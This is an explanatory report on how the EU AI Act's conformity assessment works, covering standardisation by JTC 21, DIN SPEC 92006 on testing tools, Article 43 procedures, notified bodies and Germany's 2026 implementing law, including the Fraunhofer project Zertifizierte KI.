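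Case law gives the complaint some support. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had any legal means of demanding more openness.

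Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed the substance of their standards, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its available means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced this two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had not replied publicly by early December. The suggestions put only mild pressure on it because Anjinho found no maladministration.

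The rules for European standardisation may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the think tank OpenForum Europe. For now, outsiders can follow JTC 21 mainly through occasional publications such as the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, 2025), which carries a notice that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers.

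### From user circles to DIN SPEC 92006

Zertifizierte KI's planned route into this system is through its user circles and its partner DIN. As Germany's member of CEN, DIN can send experts to JTC 21, comment on drafts and vote on them. It can also publish its own document, and this is the route that has produced a visible result.

In February 2026 DIN published DIN SPEC 92006, which sets requirements for testing tools, the software that an assessor uses, for example, to measure a model's accuracy or to feed it deliberately corrupted images. Its authors include Becker; Malms, who has headed Zertifizierte KI; and Poretschkin, the catalogue's lead author. The project had already dealt with such tools in a 2023 paper.

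DIN SPEC 92006 requires that a tool computes what it is supposed to compute (correctness), that an assessor can follow how a result came about (traceability), that a repeated test gives the same result (reproducibility), and that the tool is documented. "Tool cards" summarise the key information about a tool, as "model cards" do for AI models. These requirements are sensible because if two tools calculate a fairness metric differently and neither documents how, a company could pass with one and fail with the other.

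The catalogue did not close this gap, because the test reports it calls for are only as reliable as the software that produced the figures. But a specification for tools cannot establish which tests a system needs or what result is good enough. In the second study of the emotion recognition system, a sound tool could have confirmed the model's accuracy, but it could not have shown whether the researchers' minimum accuracy was reasonable. Requirements for tools also do not cover the provider's risk management or procedures.

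A DIN SPEC also has a different status from the standards in the table. A small group can write one within months, without the broad consensus a full standard needs. The Commission did not request DIN SPEC 92006 and cannot cite it as a harmonised standard, so using a tool that satisfies it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider can still list it in the technical documentation among the other specifications applied, to support the credibility of its test results.

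DIN SPEC 92007, also from 2026, covers test data sets. It complements the specification for tools, since even a correct tool gives misleading results on unsuitable data. Its neighbouring number and related subject suggest a link with Zertifizierte KI, but there is no clear evidence that the project produced it.

There is also no public evidence that any result of the project has entered a JTC 21 draft. None of the major drafts listed in the Luxembourg data sheet is about testing tools. This lack of evidence is less informative than it might be, because JTC 21's minutes, working documents and membership are not public. An outsider could not find out, for example, whether an expert from the project had proposed a paragraph on robustness tests. The complaint to the Ombudsman was about large companies, but because of the same secrecy, outsiders cannot judge how much a publicly funded project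 has contributed.

An international standard may be the more promising route. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, and requirements for testing tools would fit it well. JTC 21's remit includes considering international standards for adoption in Europe. If it adopted these requirements, the Commission would still have to review and cite them before they had any legal effect under the Act.

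## Who assesses high-risk systems, and Germany's capacity to do it

The missing standards also affect who carries out the conformity assessment for one group of high-risk systems. The table summarises the procedures in Article 43 of the Act, using the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled.

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as education, employment and credit | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
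| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Annex III, point 1, if standards are missing or the provider has not applied them in full | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product law, extended to the Act's requirements | Usually a notified body under that law |

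If harmonised standards are not available, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. A provider that applies these to a biometric system has the same choice as one that applies harmonised standards.

The 2026 amendment changed the rules only for regulated products, so internal control still covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Software that scores exams or rates credit, for example, does not need a notified body. *Notification*, a web page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that now supervises most AI systems, wrongly states that notified bodies must be involved whenever a system is high-risk.

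AI in vehicles and other products listed in Section B of Annex I does not undergo conformity assessment under the Act (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). The laws on those products are to incorporate the Act's requirements later. Machinery joined this group in 2026.

### What the assessor examines

*Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out three checks that the provider makes under internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The annex prescribes no particular tests, and the people who built the system may also assess it.

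A notified body looks at the same subjects but has much stronger powers, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. Then it examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable means of checking has failed.

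If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. The notified body also audits the provider periodically, and the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance.

A purely document-based assessment, which the catalogue allows, would be enough under Annex VII only if the provider's own tests were convincing.

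### Three systems under the rules

Software that ranks job applicants falls under point 4 of Annex III, so its provider must use internal control, whether or not it applies standards. The provider cannot obtain a notified body's certificate under the Act. In 2026 the European Union added Annex XIV, a list of codes that defines the types of system for which a member state can designate a notified body. The list covers regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but has no code for recruitment. An employer who wants independent evidence about recruitment software has to rely on a voluntary test.

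An emotion recognition system falls under point 1, and Annex XIV gives it its own code. Its provider may choose internal control (self-assessment) only after applying harmonised standards to show that the system itself meets the requirements. The only standard cited so far, EN 18286, covers the provider's quality management, which is a separate duty. For now, a notified body therefore has to carry out the assessment. VDE, a German testing organisation, reads the rule the same way. The Austrian researchers who tried the catalogue on such a system called their second study "self-certification", but a company could not certify the same system alone under today's conditions.

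It is less clear what happens once some of the standards exist. Under Article 43, a manufacturer of a regulated product who wants to avoid an outside assessment must apply standards "covering all requirements". The paragraph on biometric systems lacks those words, so a provider might argue that standards for data and human oversight are enough, even if none exists for robustness. Jacobs and colleagues assume that the provider must apply the standards fully. This fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise nobody outside the company would check the part that no standard covers.

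Software that detects tumours in medical scans is high-risk if the EU's medical device law requires a notified body to assess it. The same notified body then checks the Act's requirements as part of the medical assessment. Since the amendment, this assessment also expressly includes the quality management system under Article 17, which the manufacturer can combine with the one that medical device law requires. The notified body has the powers over data, tests and models described in Annex VII. The medical procedure would still apply if the device also fell under Annex III, for example because it inferred patients' emotions.

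Using existing procedures avoids two separate assessments of one device. However, the high-risk classification of AI in products follows from the product laws, which classify the product as a whole. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this takes too little account of risks specific to AI, and they doubt that all of the existing procedures suit AI systems. They work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, but write in their own names.

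A notified body for medical devices can assess AI under a transitional rule if its existing designation shows that it is independent and competent enough. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital of the EU's amendment describes the transitional power as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the requirements for medical devices apply, but the article sets only an application deadline. A body that applies on time can probably continue assessing AI while it waits for a decision, although the text has no explicit rule on this.

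### Should a provider pay for an outside test?

These rules give Zertifizierte KI a smaller role in compulsory assessment than its founders had reason to expect. The founders introduced the catalogue with the prospect that independent testing organisations would issue certificates. Under the Act, providers in most Annex III areas assess their own systems, and established notified bodies assess most regulated products. Biometrics is therefore the main new field for compulsory outside assessment. Elsewhere in Annex III, the catalogue is more likely to help providers prepare their own assessments or to serve as the basis for voluntary tests.

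There is a good case for such tests, because the provider of recruitment software chooses the fairness metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. It has a commercial reason to be lenient at each step, and neither the employer nor the rejected applicant can easily check its work. The Austrian researchers, who judged their own model, accepted a score below their own minimum. An outside tester might also have accepted that score, but would have had less reason to.

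Anna Schmitz, who co-wrote the catalogue, argues in *AI Assessment as a Building Block for Operationalizing the AI Act* that proof of quality helps to build trust even where no regulation demands it. She adds that many of the Act's requirements are still abstract, so companies can learn from pilot assessments. A pilot assessment is therefore also useful to a provider that will later assess itself.

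One argument against voluntary testing is its cost, since the provider pays for the test on top of its own internal control. Most of the standards are unfinished, so the provider may have to repeat the work against different criteria. Customers could also mistake a private certificate for official approval. Nor is an outside tester necessarily independent. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Notified bodies must at least meet legal rules on independence, and an authority monitors them, but a company that sells voluntary AI tests need not meet those rules.

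On balance, an outside test is worth paying for when a system can do serious harm and its buyers cannot examine it themselves. Recruitment software meets both conditions. The test report should state the metrics, the thresholds and who chose them, because an employer would learn very little from a seal alone.

Fraunhofer IAIS would struggle to become a notified body because it develops AI applications and advises companies on compliance. Article 31 bars notified bodies from helping to design, develop or market high-risk systems and from consultancy that could compromise their independence. The institute is better placed to supply methods and tools to other assessors, which is largely what the project set out to do.

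### The German authorities

Germany passed its implementing law after August 2025, the deadline for member states to have their notifying authorities in place. The Bundestag adopted the law on 11 June 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, consented on 10 July, and the law took effect on 29 July, the day after its publication, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) reports. The law's central part is the KI-MIG, an act on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation.

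The law mostly gives the new tasks to existing authorities. The table follows the official text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

| Task | Authority |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance, unless the law names another authority | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) |
| Market surveillance of AI in regulated products | The authorities that already supervise those products |
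| Market surveillance of AI in regulated financial business | Mainly the financial regulator BaFin |
| Designating notified bodies for regulated products | The existing notifying authority for each product law |
| Designating notified bodies for biometrics | For now, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) |
| Assessing and monitoring notified bodies for biometrics | DAkkS |

For now, the BSI, an associated partner of Zertifizierte KI, decides which organisations may assess biometric systems. It has to apply Article 31, not the project's criteria, but it knows from its own work what testing an AI system involves. Once Germany names a market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, that authority will take over the BSI's role.

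If a biometric system intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities needs an assessment under Annex VII, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and the provider cannot choose a commercial one. In Germany that authority appears to be a new independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents. State authorities supervise the systems that state bodies use, and most German police forces belong to the states. Much of this work could therefore fall to authorities that have yet to build the expertise.

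Market surveillance matters most for systems under internal control, because no outsider has to examine them before sale. The Bundesgesetzblatt text lets the authorities do some checks remotely, for example through a programming interface, and bring in outside helpers for technical work. It also sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency, which advises other authorities on difficult cases, can consult outside experts and is to publish recommendations for testing. Those recommendations are one place where the project's methods could be used officially, although the law mentions no particular method.

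### Becoming a notified body

Suppose a German testing company wants to assess emotion recognition systems. The process combines the Act with the German law:

1. The company applies to the BSI. It states which types of system it can assess, using the codes in Annex XIV. For software that analyses faces, it would need the code for emotion recognition and the one for machine learning on images and video. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one.
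2. DAkkS assesses it against Article 31. The company must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, keep their information confidential and carry liability insurance. It also needs permanent access to technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI and data.
3. If the company meets the requirements, the BSI authorises it, possibly with conditions or a time limit, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
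4. They can object within two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it rests on other evidence. The company may start only if nobody objects. After an objection, the Commission decides.
5. The Commission gives the company an identification number and adds it to the public list of notified bodies, which it keeps in its NANDO database.

A notified body may subcontract tests if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for them. The subcontractor must also meet the requirements of Article 31, which limits how far a small notified body could fill gaps in its expertise by hiring a research institute that also advises AI developers.

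The European Union's amendment simplifies designation for organisations that assess regulated products. Where a product law provides for it, an organisation can apply for designation under both that law and the AI Act with one application and be assessed once. An organisation that covers several kinds of product has to apply under the AI Act only once. This should help established testing organisations most, since they can build on existing designations and documents, while a newcomer that specialises in AI has to start from the beginning.

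### Too few assessors?

It is unclear how many bodies Germany or the EU as a whole has designated for the AI Act, how many qualified assessors the TÜV companies and other German testing organisations employ, or how long a provider would have to wait for an assessment.

Nemko, a testing company, has warned that the small number of notified bodies could create a bottleneck. It has an interest in persuading customers to prepare early, and it was writing about August 2025, well before the date when the high-risk rules are now due to apply. The warning is still plausible for biometrics, because every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body as long as standards are missing. The delay in standards therefore increases demand for assessors as well as uncertainty about the tests.

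Delayed standards also make each assessment harder. According to VDE, the draft standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, is meant to set out the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement and the division of work between provider and assessor. Until it is finished, two notified bodies could ask for different evidence about the same system.

In its statement on the ministry's draft of the German law, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the research organisation that includes Fraunhofer IAIS, asked for a permanent advisory board of outside experts at the coordination centre. It also wanted public research institutions to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers can try out AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The draft still made the Federal Network Agency the central notifying authority, which Fraunhofer welcomed because one authority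 would interpret the Act more consistently.

Fraunhofer, citing the Commission, expected that questions about metrics, benchmarks and limits for particular products would remain even after the harmonised standards were finished, and that industry would need research to answer them. It therefore asked for Zertifizierte KI and similar projects to become permanent. Fraunhofer would benefit from the funding, but its argument is sound, because a general standard can require a provider to justify an accuracy threshold without specifying what the threshold should be for tumour detection.

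The final law met some of these wishes. Research institutions and universities receive priority access to the Federal Network Agency's sandbox if their project meets the selection criteria and helps bring a system to market. The law creates no permanent advisory board, but the centre must regularly involve researchers, business, trade unions and civil society. The legislators divided the notifying role among several authorities. Because the law deals with authorities and fines, it was unlikely to secure research funding, and Zertifizierte KI still ends in December 2026.

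### Tools for a large number of systems

In response to the shortage of assessors, the project held a symposium in Cologne on 30 September and 1 October 2024 for testing companies, start-ups, researchers and lawyers. In the announcement, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Scaling AI Assessments* (2024), Maximilian Poretschkin argued that the large number of AI systems made it important to make assessments available on the market, which would require test tools and automated procedures.

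Automated tools would save assessors time on the repetitive parts of an assessment, but they would not replace assessors. A program can measure accuracy for many groups of people, feed thousands of corrupted images to a model and repeat the whole test after every update. It cannot set the thresholds, and it is little help in judging whether staff follow the company's procedures. A notified body also has to give reasons for its decision.

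The argument applies even more to internal control. Notified bodies will assess only some high-risk systems, while every provider of recruitment or credit software has to produce its own evidence. Many of these companies have no testing department. A reliable, clearly documented tool of the kind DIN SPEC 92006 describes would help them and make it easier for a market surveillance authority to repeat their tests.

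There is better evidence that the project developed tools than that assessors use them. Fraunhofer IAIS describes demonstrators and prototype test tools, and mentions a 2023 forum where people from the German AI testing field could meet. Schmitz gives seminars on trustworthy AI, advises companies and public authorities, and has helped to pilot methods on real systems. Some assessors may have learned from these activities, but there is no clear evidence that the project ran a training programme for notified bodies, and no evidence that a notified body has adopted one of its tools.
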